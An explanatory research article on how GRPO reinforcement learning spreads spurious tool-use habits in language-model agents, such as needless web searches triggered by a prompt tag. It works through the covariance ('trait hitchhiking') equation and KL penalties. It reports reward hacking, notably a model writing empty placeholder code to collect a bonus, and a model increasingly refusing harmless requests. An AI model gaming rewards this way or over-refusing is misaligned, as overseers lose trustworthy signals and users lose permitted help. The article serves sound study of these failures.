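# Spurious correlations amplified by reinforcement learning in tool-using language models

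## Tool-using models, reinforcement learning and spurious correlations

A tool-using language model, which researchers call an agent, can query a search engine, run a short program or crop an image partway through an answer, then use the result as it continues writing. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task several times and training makes the attempts that scored well more probable. The score usually depends on whether the final answer is right and seldom on which tools the model used, so the model can learn tool habits that have little to do with the task.

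In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a mixture of factual questions, where web search helps, and mathematics problems, where it does not. They put the tag WEB_INDEX_742 in front of every factual question. When they then put the same tag in front of school arithmetic problems, the model searched the web on about 40% of them, compared with less than 1% of the same problems without the tag. Its accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the answers would have noticed very little.

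People who train or run an agent need a way to tell whether it calls a tool because the task needs it. The agent may instead call the tool because the prompt has a feature that happened to coincide with the tool's use in training.

### One attempt, step by step

A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at a task, from the prompt to the final answer. For example, an agent with a search tool and a Python interpreter might be asked how many days separate the first Moon landing from the fall of the Berlin Wall. The model first writes that it needs two dates, then writes a search query between two markers that label the text as a search. When the software around the model detects the closing marker, it halts the model, sends the query to the search engine and adds the results to the text. The model continues from this longer text, which now contains 20 July 1969 and 9 November 1989. It writes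 two lines of Python between another pair of markers, and the software runs them and adds the output, 7417. The model writes that number between a pair of answer markers, which ends the rollout.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe this loop with a search engine as the only tool. They tell the model in the prompt that it can search any number of times and can answer directly if it needs no outside knowledge. A cap on the number of actions stops rollouts that never reach an answer. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of loop with both tools.

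The model calls a tool by writing text, and no separate component in the loop decides when it does so. Whether a call happens depends on the probability the model gives to the opening marker at that point. The model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible outputs for a given prompt. Anything in training that changes the probability of a few tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) can therefore change how often the agent searches.

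### Reward on the final answer only

Jin and colleagues gave each rollout a score of 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer as a string, and 0 if not. They gave no points for good queries or for choosing not to search. Yang and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether the answers agreed, since a fraction and a decimal can be the same number, but the score was still 1 or 0 and depended only on the final answer. Larger systems follow a similar pattern. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes search training in which the correctness of the final answer is the primary signal, with light checks on intermediate search results where available.

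The appeal is obvious. Right answers are cheap to check, and nobody has to write down in advance which questions deserve a search. The cost shows up in a small formula that Yang and colleagues give for the chance of reward on a prompt $x$:

$$P(R=1 \mid x) = \sum_{T} \pi(T \mid x)\, P(R=1 \mid x, T)$$

Here $\pi(T \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy picks tool $T$, and $P(R=1 \mid x, T)$ is the probability of a right answer after picking $T$. If searching and not searching give the same chance of a right answer, the sum stays the same however the policy splits its probability between them. Something other than expected reward will then determine which one the policy prefers.

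### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

Agents are often trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that uses rewards to update the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and instead compares rollouts with one another.

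For each prompt the current policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the rollout's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the average for the same prompt. Yang and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per prompt. If six of the eight are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

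GRPO then gives that one number to every token of the rollout. The update raises the probability of all tokens in the six right rollouts and lowers the probability of all tokens in the two wrong ones. Jin and colleagues masked the text returned by the search engine out of the update because the model did not write it, but they kept the query in. So if one of the six right rollouts contains a pointless web search, the tokens of that search query receive +0.58, the same as the arithmetic that produced the answer, while a sensible search in a wrong rollout receives −1.73.

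*ECHO* (2026) describes using the final outcome to credit every step as simple but noisy in long tool-use tasks, where only a few of the searches and decisions support the final answer. *TACO* (2026) similarly reports that, for agents that edit images with code, an outcome reward cannot precisely separate useful calls from redundant or misleading ones. Over many rollouts, these errors would tend to cancel if searching were statistically unrelated to success, but they add up when the two are correlated. Habits that the reward does not target can then grow, as *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed.

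The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger on questions where nearly all the rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation there is small. With four right answers out of eight, a right rollout has an advantage of +1. With one right answer out of eight, that rollout has an advantage of about +2.65, and whatever else it contained is reinforced just as strongly. If all eight agree, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

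GRPO also has two mechanisms that restrain changes to the policy. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability any further once it has moved outside a narrow band around its value at sampling time. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* used this penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. Yang and colleagues set the coefficient to zero, so the penalty did not restrain any drift in tool use in their runs.

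### Spurious correlations, cues and needless calls

The idea of a spurious correlation predates tool-using agents, and the standard example comes from image classification. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A classifier trained to identify the type of bird can do well on this training set by using the bird itself, and nearly as well by using only the background.

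Splitting the data into groups, one for each combination of label and background, shows whether a classifier relies on the background. Two of the four groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, break the usual link between bird and background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images, with the groups weighted by their share of the training data, but reached only 60.0% on its worst group. The average hid this failure because the groups that expose it were rare. The same network classified every group of training images perfectly, so training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either.

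Spurious correlations occur in text too. In a dataset of sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues also used, words such as "never" and "nobody" were correlated with the label "contradiction", an accident of how paid workers had written the sentences. The problem persisted in bigger models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 spurious patterns to test 15 models that answer questions about images, and even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns.

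A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between a feature and success that does not reflect what the task requires. For a tool-using agent, the feature is a cue in the surface form of the prompt, such as a tag, that appears with a tool in training but does not make the tool necessary. Yang and colleagues count a policy as relying on a spurious cue if the cue makes it much more likely to pick the tool than the question alone would, and picking the tool does not make a correct answer more likely. They do not require the tool to do harm, since a model can run a useless search, ignore the results and still answer correctly.

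The same grouping also applies here, with the type of question replacing the type of bird and the tag replacing the background. But Yang and colleagues tagged every factual question and no mathematics problem, so the groups that would contradict the correlation were empty, whereas the bird classifier's training data had at least a few counterexamples.

A needless call is a tool call that does not raise the chance of a right answer on that task. Whether a call is needless depends on the model, so the same calculator call can be needless for one model and necessary for another. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, ran each of four small models ten times on every question without tools, and counted a tool as unnecessary for a model on a question only if all ten answers were right. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B called the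 calculator without needing it on 38.2% of questions and failed to call it when needed on 3.5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 15.0% and 39.0%.

Requiring ten correct answers out of ten is a reasonable but imperfect test of whether a model can answer a question without tools. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time passes only about 60% of the time. The test also doesn't measure whether a tool would help. A model may fail a hard proof every time without tools, but if a web search wouldn't help either, the search is unnecessary even though the model needs help.

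### Reward hacking and plain overuse

People often describe pointless tool calls as reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy for the true goal leads to poor performance on the goal itself. For agents with tools, Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes it as gaining high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the task. Under both definitions, the behaviour earns reward.

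Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a clear example in *DeepEyesV2*. They wanted an image model to solve problems by writing code, but under plain reinforcement learning it gradually stopped writing code, so they added a bonus for writing it. At first the model wrote programs that ran. With more training, it settled on exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. These empty blocks earned the bonus but added nothing else to the reward.

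The web search on a tagged arithmetic problem is different, because removing it from the rollout would not change the score. Developers can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the reward would fall if the behaviour were removed and the answer stayed the same. If it would, the scoring is flawed and the developer should fix it. If it would not, the behaviour is not itself rewarded, and the model learned it because it happened to occur alongside something that was.

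Some behavior is hard to classify as either reward hacking or a needless habit. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) applies the term "tool-call hacking" to agents that earn reward for well-formed calls and correct answers while their reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. The term is fair when the reward includes points for the form of the call. If the reward depended only on the answer, the same transcript would show only a needless habit. Spurious correlations can also enter the reward itself. In a blog post, Deng and Yang (2024) discuss preference data in which people's choices correlate with longer responses. A model trained on such data learns to write longer responses without writing better ones, because length itself earns reward.

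Tool overuse is a related problem. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) gave a range of models a code tool and counted calls on school arithmetic problems that each model could solve at least half the time without it. The models averaged 0.93 calls per problem. One of them, ReTool-32B, made about three calls per problem, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 92%. Training on outcomes alone made overuse worse, and a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8 on competition mathematics. Some of the extra calls may have been worthwhile because those problems are hard, but the count exceeded the upper limit that Zeng and colleagues had estimated for reasonable use. When they subtracted 0.05 points per call from the reward for right answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's average across three test sets fell from 5.1 rounds to 1.7, and its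 accuracy fell by about one point.

Excessive tool use can arise without any cue in the prompt, because when training doesn't penalise tool calls, even a tiny gain in accuracy is enough to favour making them. Yang and colleagues state that the fault they study is distinct from excessive tool use, and counting calls can't distinguish the two. If half of a set of arithmetic problems carry a tag, an agent that searches on 20% of all the problems makes as many searches as one that searches on 40% of the tagged problems and none of the others. Telling these agents apart requires comparing their behaviour on the same questions with and without the tag.

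## How a training update spreads a habit that earns nothing

A needless search receives the same advantage as the rest of its rollout, so training can make such searches more common even though they add nothing to the reward. Soubki and colleagues derived an equation for how much this changes a habit's frequency. The equation holds for any training method, and a group of eight rollouts is enough to illustrate it.

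### The covariance equation

Suppose someone can decide, by reading a prompt $x$ and a rollout $a$, whether the rollout contains a needless call. Give the pair a score $s(x,a)$ of 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The level of the habit at training step $t$ is the average score:

$$H_t = \sum_{x,a} P_t(x,a)\, s(x,a)$$

$P_t(x,a)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $x$ and then getting rollout $a$ from the current policy. When the scores are 1 and 0, $H_t$ is the share of rollouts that contain the needless call.

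An update changes the policy and therefore changes $P_t$ to $P_{t+1}$. The ratio of the two is the factor by which the update multiplies the probability of each rollout:

$$\omega_t(x,a) = \frac{P_{t+1}(x,a)}{P_t(x,a)}$$

A rollout with $\omega = 1.1$ has become 10% more probable. The probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average of $\omega$ under the old policy is 1. The update can therefore make some rollouts more probable only by making others less probable.

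The new level of the habit is the average, under the old policy, of the score multiplied by $\omega$. Subtracting the old level gives the change:

$$\Delta H_t = E_t[\omega_t s] - E_t[s] = E_t[\omega_t s] - E_t[\omega_t]\,E_t[s] = \operatorname{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s)$$

The middle step multiplies the second term by $E_t[\omega_t]$, which equals 1. The result is a covariance by definition. A habit becomes more common in an update exactly when the rollouts that contain it gain probability, on average, relative to those that don't.

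This version assumes that a rollout keeps its score. If the score itself changes by $\Delta s_t$ during the update, a second term appears:

$$\Delta H_t = \operatorname{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s_t) + E_t[\omega_t\, \Delta s_t]$$

Soubki and colleagues call the first term selection and the second transmission. For a habit that is visible in the output, transmission is zero, because a transcript that contains a web search still contains it after the model is updated. Transmission matters for properties inside the network, because the same text can produce a different pattern of internal activity after an update and so receive a different score.

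Biologists know the formula as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It implies that selecting for one trait can also change traits correlated with it. For example, from 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in language models "trait hitchhiking", where training makes a habit more or less common as it shifts probability between outputs, even though the reward does not explicitly target that habit.

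The equation also implies that selection cannot change how common a habit is if the habit appears in all of the model's rollouts or in none, because the covariance is then zero. The reward does not appear in the equation, and it affects the habit only through $\omega$, that is, through how the update changes each rollout's probability.

### A group of eight rollouts

In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts the same arithmetic problem eight times, and in four attempts it runs a web search that contributes nothing to the answer. Three of the four attempts with a search are right, compared with one of the four without. The agent works more carefully on some attempts than on others, and careful attempts tend to include both a search and a sound calculation, so searching correlates with correct answers without causing them.

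With half of the eight answers right, each right rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1.

| Rollouts | Right (+1) | Wrong (−1) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the needless search | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Without it | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |

The covariance between advantage and habit is the average of advantage times habit score over all eight rollouts, with nothing to subtract because the advantages average zero. The rollouts without a search contribute zero and the others contribute a total of 3 − 1 = 2, so the covariance is 2/8 = 0.25.

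In this example, the update multiplies each rollout's probability by $\omega = 1 + 0.1A$, which is 1.1 for right rollouts and 0.9 for wrong ones. The covariance between $\omega$ and the habit is then 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the habit rises from 50% to 52.5%. Adding the probabilities directly gives the same result, because the total probability of rollouts with a search rises from 4/8 to (3 × 1.1 + 0.9)/8 = 0.525.

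When all eight answers in a group are right, every advantage is zero, so the covariance is also zero, however many of the rollouts contain a search. As the model gets better at a type of problem, more of its groups consist entirely of right answers. These groups do nothing to discourage a needless search that the model learned earlier, because no rollout scored higher without it.

Groups this small also produce covariances by chance. Suppose searching is unrelated to success, four of eight rollouts contain a search, and four right answers fall at random among the eight. In 34 of the 70 possible arrangements, almost half, the right answers are split unevenly between rollouts with a search and rollouts without one. These chance covariances favour the habit as often as they disfavour it, so they largely cancel over many groups.

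### Growth over many updates

An increase of 2.5 percentage points is small, but the next update starts from the higher level. The natural scale for tracking these changes is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the habit's probability to the probability of its absence. In the example, the odds rose from 1 to 4.2/3.8, or about 1.105, which raised the log-odds by about 0.1.

If the gap between the two average advantages stays at 1 and each update multiplies the odds by $e^{0.1}$, the log-odds rise by 0.1 at every step. A habit that starts at 5% has log-odds of −2.94, so it needs about 30 steps to reach 50% and about 59 to reach 95%. It reaches 12.5% after ten steps and 28% after twenty. The first step adds only half a percentage point, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

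In real training, the gap won't stay at 1. The model may learn to calculate carefully without searching, and then rollouts with a search no longer do better than the rest and the gap closes. The habit stops growing but doesn't disappear, because a gap of zero neither strengthens nor weakens it. Only a penalty for the habit, or an association with failure, would reduce it.

The constant rise in log-odds is also a simplification. Geodesic's post *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a policy with one adjustable number per action. The ordinary gradient update to each number is proportional to the action's advantage multiplied by its current probability, so rare actions get small updates because the model seldom samples them. For two actions with a reward gap of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the log-odds rise by about 0.01 per step when the habit is at 5% and by 0.05 when it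 is at 50%. Under this rule, the habit takes roughly 124 steps to climb from 5% to 50%, compared with 30 under the constant rise.

The same rule can also strengthen a habit that makes no difference to the reward. Suppose a model searches and answers correctly 30% of the time, answers correctly without searching 10% of the time, and answers wrongly the other 60%. The average reward is 0.4, and both kinds of right answer earn 0.6 more than that. But the update is proportional to probability times this difference, which is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for right answers with a search and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for those without. Right answers with a search were already three times as common as those without, and their lead grows although searching earns nothing extra. Geodesic prove that, when updates are small and exact, the ratio between two equally good actions keeps moving in favour of the one that started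 ahead, as long as some worse action still has any probability.

With sampled rollouts, luck can decide how much a model favours one good action over another. When Geodesic started both good actions at the same probability and repeated the training, the runs ended with very different mixtures of the two, because early samples that happened to favour one action made later samples of it more likely. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the differences between runs. These are three-action toy models, and Geodesic do not present them as proof about language models. They do show why accidental covariances cancel less reliably than might be expected, since a chance increase early in training changes what the model samples afterwards.

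### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty is the obvious candidate for a restraint. Training with one maximises the average reward minus a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The policy that achieves the maximum has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each output keeps its starting probability $\pi_0$, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward $r$. If there are only two actions, with the habit and without it, and their rewards differ by $\Delta r$, the formula reduces to an addition on the log-odds scale:

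$$\text{final log-odds} = \text{starting log-odds} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model shows a habit in 10% of rollouts, and rollouts with the habit score 0.05 more on average. With $\beta = 0.01$, this gap adds $0.05/0.01 = 5$ to the log-odds of the habit, which multiplies the odds by about 148. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 16.5:1, so the habit ends up in about 94% of rollouts. With $\beta = 0.04$, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, the same gap raises the habit to about 28%.

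If the gap is zero, the habit ends at 10% for any positive $\beta$. The penalty therefore pulls back a habit that has drifted by luck, but it does not reduce the 10% rate that the starting model already had. With a weak penalty, a gap of five points in accuracy can still turn an occasional habit into a nearly universal one.

The 94% figure assumes that the model chooses between two actions and that this choice fixes its chance of success. That assumption is reasonable if searching helps a little, but much less so if searching merely accompanies careful work. Suppose that rollouts with the search are right 80% of the time and the others 75%, and that training can adjust the probability of every complete rollout separately. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and $\beta = 0.01$, training nearly eliminates wrong rollouts and keeps the right ones in their starting proportions. The share of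 rollouts with a search then rises only from 10% to about 10.6% (0.08 / 0.755), even though the gap in success rates and the penalty are the same as before.

So the final level depends heavily on whether training can separate the search from whatever made the answers right. GRPO does this poorly within a single rollout, since all the tokens share an advantage, but better over many rollouts, because care and searching sometimes occur separately. A real run probably falls between the two calculations. It may also stop well before the maximum, since the formula gives only the level training would eventually reach, not how quickly it would get there.

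### Habits in the output and cues in the prompt

A needless search can occur in some of a prompt's eight rollouts and not in others. GRPO compares those rollouts with each other, so it can reinforce the search directly. It cannot compare a prompt that has a tag with one that lacks it, because all eight rollouts in the group answer the same prompt.

In the covariance equation, the average of $\omega$ over any single prompt's rollouts is 1, because a policy update changes how the model responds to a prompt but cannot change how often the prompt appears. A property of the prompt alone, such as the tag, therefore has zero covariance with $\omega$. Training cannot make the tag more common and can only change how likely the model is to search when the tag is there.

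The habit spreads through generalisation. When rollouts with a search do better on a tagged factual question, the update makes searching more probable on that prompt by adjusting parameters that the model also uses for every other prompt. Part of the adjustment depends on the question's subject, part on its being a factual question, and part on the tag. The next prompts have new subjects but the same tag, so the part that depends on the tag accumulates over successive updates, while the parts that depend on particular subjects are spread thinly across many subjects.

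Yang and colleagues' model searched on fewer than 1% of arithmetic problems without the tag and about 40% with it, a difference of at least 4.2 on the log-odds scale. If each update on tagged factual questions raised the log-odds of searching by 0.1, and half of that increase carried over to any other prompt with the tag, roughly 84 updates would account for the difference. Nobody has measured the fraction that carries over, and it may not be constant. But every factual prompt had the same tag, so even a modest carry-over could build up over many updates.

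Even tagged arithmetic problems in the training data might not have discouraged the habit much, because a search that leaves the answer unchanged doesn't affect the reward, so there is little pressure to stop searching. In *Puria's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Puria (2026) describes the tendency to act on a given motivation as generalising between domains according to how similar they are. For a cue, the relevant similarity depends on how the model represents it internally. An arithmetic problem and a question about a capital city have little in common, but an identical opening tag may be enough for an update on one to affect the other.

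The two routes often operate together. A model can learn to search habitually because searches accompany careful work within groups, and the resulting updates can tie that habit to a tag because the groups in which searching was rewarded all had that tag.

### Three tests of the equation

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a policy small enough to enumerate. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and each of the 8,192 prompt-action pairs had its own adjustable parameter. An update on one prompt therefore did not affect the others, so the habit could not spread by the cue route, only by selection among a prompt's own actions. Each pair had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning the reward, and a fixed yes-or-no habit that did not affect that chance. The researchers varied how strongly the habit correlated with quality and how common it was at the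 start. They then ran 2,000 GRPO updates with eight sampled actions per prompt, without clipping or a KL penalty.

The reward changed in the same way in every setting because the habit did not affect it. The habit's frequency rose where it was more common among high-quality actions and fell where it was more common among low-quality ones. Adding up the covariances reproduced these changes exactly, as it had to, because the equation is an identity and the researchers could compute every term. They learned more by estimating the covariance from samples, which is necessary with a language model. With at least 64 samples per update, the final error was about half a percentage point or less, while smaller samples produced errors of up to 2.4 points.

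For the second test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on four-option arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. A hint such as "Another person suggested D" appeared above the question. The reward was 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a sixth condition had no hints. The researchers ran each condition three times, with 100 updates per run. Each update used 16 new questions, with eight responses to each.

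They then presented 512 other questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint, in wordings the model had not seen during training. They counted how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint recommended it, and subtracted how often it chose that option when the hint recommended another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. Because of the subtraction, a model that tends to choose B whatever the hint gets no credit for following a hint of B.

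By the end of training, models given hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models given hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or no hints, ended with a score near zero. The summed covariances, averaged over the three runs of each condition, came within 0.033 of the measured change.

The break between 25% and 50% makes sense, since a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Copying a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, and copying one that is right 10% of the time is worse. A hint that is right half the time is useful to a small model that must answer within 16 tokens, which leaves almost no room to work out the sum. The experiment is therefore not a pure case of a habit that earns nothing. In the conditions where copying spread, it was probably a good way to earn reward, and a model that stopped copying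 without learning to calculate would have scored less. The reward did not target the resulting tendency to keep copying when the hints were wrong. The tagged searches that Yang and colleagues studied are a cleaner example.

Hint-following also combines the two routes. The hint is part of the prompt, so it is the same for every response in the group. Whether the model follows it varies between responses, so GRPO can reinforce that choice directly. The habit's spread to new questions and wordings then required generalisation.

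The third test concerned properties inside the network. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a two-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They measured its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activity at one layer using a few features at a time from a large set. They chose 15 of the 32,768 features: the five whose activity correlated most positively with right answers before training, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, so a given text always produced the same feature scores and the transmission term was zero.

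Over 20 updates, the features that had correlated with right answers generally became more active and those that had correlated with wrong answers became less active, while the neutral features changed little. Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates. The model's accuracy improved for longer, rising from about 16% in the earliest training batches to about 63% in the last ones. The KL penalty used in these runs, with a coefficient of 0.02, did not prevent the early shift. For the ten correlated features, the correlation between the predicted and measured change at each update was 0.98, and the slope of the line relating them was 1.02, where a slope of 1 would mean that the predictions were exactly the right size.

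When the researchers trained all the layers instead, the transmission term also contributed, with an average size of 55% of the measured change for the positively correlated features but only 2% for the negatively correlated ones. For one feature, the two terms had opposite signs. In the first three updates, selection raised its level by about 0.10 in each of the three runs, because the model produced more of the texts that activated it. Transmission lowered it by about 0.15, because the same texts now activated it less. Anyone who tracked only the average would have seen a decline and concluded that training selected against the feature. The early estimates relied on very few effective samples, so the researchers measured both terms again with fresh rollouts and found the same signs in all three runs.

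### Accounting and forecasting

The equation cannot by itself warn a developer before a run begins. Computing $\omega$ requires the probability of each rollout after the update, so the developer must already have the updated model. For this reason, Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting mechanism. The 0.98 correlation between prediction and measurement confirms that their sampling method works, but it does not test a theory of why the update took the form it did, because the equation would hold for any update, including a random one.

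The covariance equals the change in the habit's level, so if the habit is visible in the output, a developer can measure that change without the equation by counting the needless calls at two saved checkpoints. The equation is useful for breaking the change down by type of prompt. The total is an average of the covariances within each prompt, so the developer can add up the contributions from tagged and untagged prompts separately, or from problems of different difficulty, to find where the habit increased.

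The estimate gets harder as rollouts get longer. The factor $\omega$ is a product over all the tokens the model wrote (text returned by a tool drops out because its source does not depend on the policy). Small changes per token multiply into large differences between rollouts, so a few samples can dominate the average. In the runs that trained all layers, 512 samples compared across the first three updates carried about as much information as 6 to 12 independent ones. No response in those runs was longer than 256 tokens, whereas an agent's transcript can run to many thousands. Comparing adjacent checkpoints helps. In the runs that trained only the upper layers, it never left fewer than 369 effective samples out of 512.

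A forecast would require knowing $\omega$ in advance. The example with eight rollouts assumed a value for it by letting each rollout's probability change in proportion to its own advantage. In a language model, all rollouts share the same parameters, so a rollout's probability also changes when training reinforces something else. The association between habit and reward changes too as the policy changes. In the feature experiment, the correlation before training generally predicted the right direction of change for the ten correlated features, but features with similar correlations changed by different amounts and along different paths.

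Researchers already used the behavioral selection model to make such forecasts informally. It holds that patterns of thought or behaviour associated with high reward become more common during reinforcement learning. In Puria's restatement, a highly rewarded behaviour improves with practice and also strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations the agent could have acted on in the same context. This helps predict when rollouts that search will lose their advantage. If an agent gets better at answering without a search faster than it gets better at answering with one, the advantage shrinks and may reverse. If the agent already searches most of the time, it mainly practises answering with a search, and the advantage can persist. The behavioral selection model gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

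*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper is by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework is meant to give researchers a shared basis for testing the qualitative arguments that currently dominate the subject, and to identify which pressures favour misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. Apollo Research reports that it verified the framework empirically across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

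## What changes compared with a supervised classifier

Reinforcement learning produced habits of this kind before language models had tools. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite this example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, alongside a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the features of the disease.

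Geirhos and colleagues (2020) discussed this reliance on spurious correlations in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Testing on a level with the coin on the left, or on X-rays from a new hospital, would reveal the two shortcuts above. A needless web search is harder to detect, and the remedies developed for classifiers are harder to apply to it.

### Where the error appears

A classifier's only output is its prediction, so relying on a spurious cue produces wrong labels when the cue no longer matches the label. This is why the bird classifier's accuracy fell to 60% on its worst group. An agent, however, can choose the wrong tool and still answer correctly. Despite its needless searches, Yang and colleagues' model solved 83.0% of the tagged arithmetic problems, compared with 84.4% of the untagged ones.

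Another cue, an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, did reduce accuracy. The model solved 81.6% of the same arithmetic problems with this cue, compared with 93.4% without it. It searched on only 9.5% of the cued problems, so even if every search led to a wrong answer, the searches could not explain the whole 11.8-point drop.

Reinforcement learning does not hide the error by itself. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, used GRPO to train a model to rate image quality, rewarding scores close to the average human rating. They added a sentence to each prompt claiming that the image came from a good or a bad source, and made the claim agree with the human rating on about 90% of the training images. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings was 0.88 on test images where the claims still agreed with the ratings, and −0.03 when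 the researchers reversed the claims. Because the cue affected the graded output directly, reversing it exposed the shortcut as plainly as photos of waterbirds on land do in a bird classifier.

The same reversal might leave a tool-using agent's accuracy untouched.

### Who produces the training data

The bird classifier's training set contained 56 waterbirds on land, and the network was trained on all of them in every pass through the data, regardless of its predictions. An agent's prompts are usually fixed too, but its rollouts come from the current policy. If the agent searches on half of its attempts at a problem, a group of eight attempts almost always includes one without a search. At a search rate of 90%, only 57% of groups include one, and at 99%, fewer than 8% do. Those attempts are the only direct evidence that the model can solve the problem without searching, so the habit becomes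 harder to unlearn as the search rate rises.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that the probability of a response in the base model strongly affects how easily reinforcement learning can teach it, but only when rewards are sparse. This is relevant to many agents because a single point for a correct final answer is a sparse reward on hard problems, where few attempts earn it.

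Fixed data don't guarantee that training will correct a spurious correlation either. The bird classifier labelled every group of training images perfectly, which left its 56 counterexamples with little influence on further training. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in models trained to refuse harmful requests. Under both supervised and reinforcement learning, refusals came to depend on alarming keywords and the formatting around the request. In their reinforcement learning run, the model refused more and more harmless requests even after the reward had nearly levelled off. They suggest that relying on these simple features lowered the training loss, or raised the reward, so quickly that little signal remained for learning what the user intended.

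### Matching a frequency and maximising a reward

Suppose that 100 training prompts have a tag, that searching is the right choice on 80 of them and answering directly on the other 20, and that the model cannot tell the two kinds apart. A classifier usually trains on log-loss, which charges it the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If $p$ is the probability of choosing to search when the tag is present, the average loss is

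$$L(p) = -0.8 \ln p - 0.2 \ln(1-p)$$

The slope of the loss, $-0.8/p + 0.2/(1-p)$, is zero at $p = 0.8$, so the classifier settles at the frequency in the data. Raising $p$ further would add more loss on the 20 exceptions than it removes on the other examples. The overall loss rises from 0.50 at 80% to 0.93 at 99%.

An agent that earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one has an average reward of

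$$J(p) = 0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

This average rises linearly up to $p = 1$. Searching 80% of the time earns 0.68 and searching every time earns 0.80, so training pushes the search rate towards 100%. If searching does no harm on the 20 exceptions, the agent earns the reward there either way. The average is then $0.2 + 0.8p$, which rises faster with $p$, so the push towards searching is stronger.

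A classifier that has to give one label also picks the majority, so it would choose "search" on all 100 prompts. The two objectives lead to different probabilities, which matters when a model samples its output. A language model that has learned from examples an 80% probability of searching on tagged prompts will search on 80% of them if it samples from its unadjusted probabilities. At a temperature of 0.75, which makes likely choices likelier and which Yang and colleagues used for their rollouts, the rate becomes 86%. If the model always takes the most probable option, the rate is 100%.

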